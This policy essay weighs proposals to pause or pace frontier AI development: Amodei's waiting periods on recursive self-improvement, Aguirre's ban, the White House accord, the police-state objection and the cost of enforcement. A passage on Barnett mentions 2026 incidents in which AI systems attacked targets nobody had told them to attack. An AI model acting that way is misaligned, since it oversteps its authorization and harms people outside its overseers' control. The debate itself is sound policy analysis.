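In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", calling on governments to pace frontier development. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a guest article on Noahpinion, found evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. It presented the effect on the speed of AI progress and the severity of the risks as less certain. It still recommended preparing, partly because a public backlash against AI could otherwise lead to crude measures such as broad bans on new data centres. Accelerationists have reason to take that argument seriously, since they would dislike such a ban far more than a prepared slowdown.

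In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do show what can go wrong, so he thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. This fits the economists' point that waiting has value only if people learn something in the meantime.

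Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it. He said that none of this meant halting training.

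In November Amodei asked Congress to turn much of this into law, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors. Anthropic now keeps each new frontier model away from research on future models for 14 days, with an exception for safety work. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) notes that Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Even if a model could build its successor instantly, a 14-day wait would allow no more than 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait no more than four. While new models still take months to build, the 14-day wait is easy for Anthropic to keep and slows it very little.

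OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): authoritarian states might build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that bound every relevant party. Such a pause would remove the first reason, leaving disagreement about AI's benefits and whether it can be built safely. Mowshowitz does not think Amodei has shown that it can be.

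The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, had published a stricter plan, Keep The Future Human, in 2025. Its chapter *Engineering the future* would bar AI that combines high autonomy, generality and high capability. Developers could still build systems with one of these properties and, with more care, two. The plan would allow AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, because it is narrow. It would also allow a capable general system that only answers questions. It would cap computing power to prevent superintelligence.

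Aguirre thinks we would lose surprisingly little, because doctors and scientists with good tools could do most of what people want from superintelligence. He admits that curing every disease would take longer, but replies that humanity can build superintelligence later, once it is safe, and almost everyone will still benefit. That is true of future generations but leaves out the people who would die in the meantime, whom Bostrom counts in his person-affecting calculations.

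Aguirre would lift the ban when developers can guarantee safety. He defines a guarantee as a probability of failure together with a reason to believe it, which is less strict than the full scientific certainty the Philippine court demanded for Golden Rice. Engineers already provide such figures for other dangerous machines, but nobody yet knows how to calculate one for a superintelligence, so the ban might last a very long time.

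### Trump, the accelerationists and the White House accord

President Trump has opposed any slowdown. In late September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to CBS News and the Associated Press.

On the day of that vow, 29 September, he presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. They agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6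 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that nobody can enforce it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also sets no common method of testing. None of its four layers limits the speed of development, though the outside auditors could make a company's voluntary pause easier to trust.

Amodei's November essay drew a sharper attack from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil. Le Pogam called the regulator the plan's single point of failure. He said Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also said that regulating a few rich laboratories would let them write the rules and shut out newcomers.

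The complaint about officials has some force. Amodei would let an agency extend the 90-day waiting period, and if there were no limit on extensions, the agency could turn the wait into a permanent ban. Congress could limit the number of extensions or require its own vote on each. The complaint about newcomers is weaker here, because a wait that applies only to models that advance the frontier slows the leaders and gives everyone else time to catch up.

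Competition is a harder problem. According to Amodei, the leading American laboratories are usually only a few months apart, and their lead over Chinese ones is rarely more than a year. A company that waits six weeks loses a good part of its lead, and Google's releases that autumn show that rivals don't have to wait too. This is an argument against long pauses by a single company and for rules that bind all of them.

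### Whether a long pause needs a police state

In a 2023 debate, the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett made the strongest objection to a lasting pause. If some countries ban advanced AI, research may move to countries that do not. Methods also keep improving, so eventually someone might build artificial general intelligence (AGI) on a personal computer. To prevent that, a government would have to watch every computer owner in the world. Belrose feared that the global government this would require would make permanent tyranny much more likely, and she counts such a tyranny as an existential catastrophe.

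Barnett said that supporters of a pause do not necessarily want a police state. He would even accept one if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he thought the arguments predicting catastrophe were abstract and had little to do with how real AI systems behave. The incidents of 2026 supply some of the evidence he found missing, since real systems attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. But the attacks did limited damage and do not come close to showing that a catastrophe is imminent.

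AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* replies that regulation has often held back one technology while society otherwise carried on. No American reactor begun after 1978 started up until 2023, because regulation made reactors too expensive, but other industries kept growing. Someone who learned of this gap in 1978 might have expected a nuclear war, an economic collapse or an Orwellian state to be the cause.

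The essay gives many other examples. Opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even research on geoengineering. Regulators have almost eliminated trials that deliberately infect volunteers. China arrested a researcher who had genetically modified human beings. Nobody has tested a nuclear bomb more powerful than the one the Soviet Union exploded in 1961.

AI Impacts explains this by noting that most new work in a field clusters in one or a few cities, and that a cluster that regulation destroys usually does not reappear abroad. When American courts broke up the Bell telephone system in the 1980s, the research community at Bell Labs, which had invented the transistor, fragmented. Preventing an invention is therefore easier than stopping its spread, because copying is much easier once somebody has shown that the invention works. Advanced AI also depends on a few suppliers and on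 large, expensive collections of chips that are fairly easy to track.

Hanson's complaint that regulators everywhere copy one another supports this reply. If governments adopt the same rules without being forced to, a technology can stall worldwide without a world government.

The examples are less convincing as evidence that a determined rival would hold back. France and South Korea kept building reactors, and American utilities had commercial reasons to stop. Many people also expect AGI to give its owner a decisive advantage over other countries, which a reactor does not. Biological weapons are a closer comparison, and AI Impacts acknowledges that the Soviet Union kept developing them after signing treaties against doing so.

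Some opponents think a future without AGI would be terrible even with no police state. The blogger Scott Alexander estimated about a 20 percent chance that AI destroys the world, but a more than 50 percent chance of death or severe decline within a century if AI never arrives. He still thought short, carefully designed pauses could help. AI Impacts considers the 50 percent figure far too high. For comparison, Ord's estimates for the next century are about 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and one in a million for asteroids.

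The two sides partly agree on how long a pause could last. Most of the historical pauses lasted about 50 years, and Barnett agrees that existing institutions might manage that for AI. He thinks a 1,000-year pause would need something more drastic. AI Impacts doubts that even a police state would last that long, since each generation has to persuade the next to maintain it. Ordinary institutions have sustained pauses much longer than the year or two Amodei has in mind.

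### Three kinds of pause compared

A company pause, a verified international pause and an indefinite ban stop mostly the same activity, but they differ in every other respect that matters to critics. The international column describes a treaty nobody has yet signed, and the last column follows Aguirre's plan.

| | Company pause | Verified international pause | Indefinite ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | One company's training or tests | Training runs above an agreed size in the countries that sign | AI that is highly autonomous, general and highly capable, anywhere |
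| Trigger | An incident, a test result or an unmet safety standard | An agreed test result or date | None, since it applies at once |
| Expiry | When the company is satisfied | A fixed date, unless the parties renew it | When someone can guarantee safety, if ever |
| Enforcement | Managers, perhaps with outside evaluators | Inspectors at large data centres and chip factories | The same inspectors at first, and later many more |

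The international pause is the hardest of the three to start. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more hopeful about domestic regulation than about agreements between countries, though it warns against ruling out an extraordinary international effort. Inspection would be easier than it is for many weapons, because one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a data centre with tens of thousands of those chips uses as much electricity as a town. Inspectors would not need to enter homes, so Belrose's objection does not apply to a treaty that ends before home computers become powerful enough to matter.

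### Cheaper computing and the drift towards stasis

How soon that happens depends on the price of computing and on how efficiently developers use it. Suppose training a forbidden system costs $1 billion today. The first row of the table assumes that the computation needed halves every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated for language models, and that the price of computing halves every two and a half years. AI Impacts expects methods to improve much more slowly during a long pause, as money and talent move elsewhere, so in the second row the computation needed halves only every four years. In the third row, chips also improve more slowly, so the price of computing halves only every ten years.

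| | Cost after 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and chips improve quickly | $1,900 | Less than a cent | Less than a cent |
| Methods improve slowly | $11 million | $120,000 | 16 cents |
| Methods and chips both improve slowly | $88 million | $7.8 million | $5,400 |

No trend is likely to continue so smoothly for decades, and the figures assume that somebody knows how to build the system. They still show how enforcement grows as the cost falls. At $1 billion, inspectors have to watch a few companies and governments. At $11 million, they have to watch thousands of firms and universities, and at $5,400, they have to watch almost anyone with a good income.

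AI Impacts is right that slower research would help a great deal, but in the second row it only postpones the problem. The delay is much longer in the third row, but it requires holding back an industry that supplies hospitals, telephones and weather forecasters. A government trying to keep the ban effective would also be tempted to forbid researchers from publishing better training methods, including methods that make harmless models cheaper. Each step would seem a small addition to a rule people already accepted, but together they would turn a limit on one kind of AI into control over computing in general, which is stasis in Postrel's sense.

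A treaty could guard against this by listing the places inspectors may enter and by lapsing when inspecting those places is no longer enough. Governments would then have perhaps ten or twenty years to improve alignment and build defences. Only people who think AGI will almost certainly kill everyone, whenever it comes, have to answer Belrose's objection in full, because they will not accept a ban that lapses.
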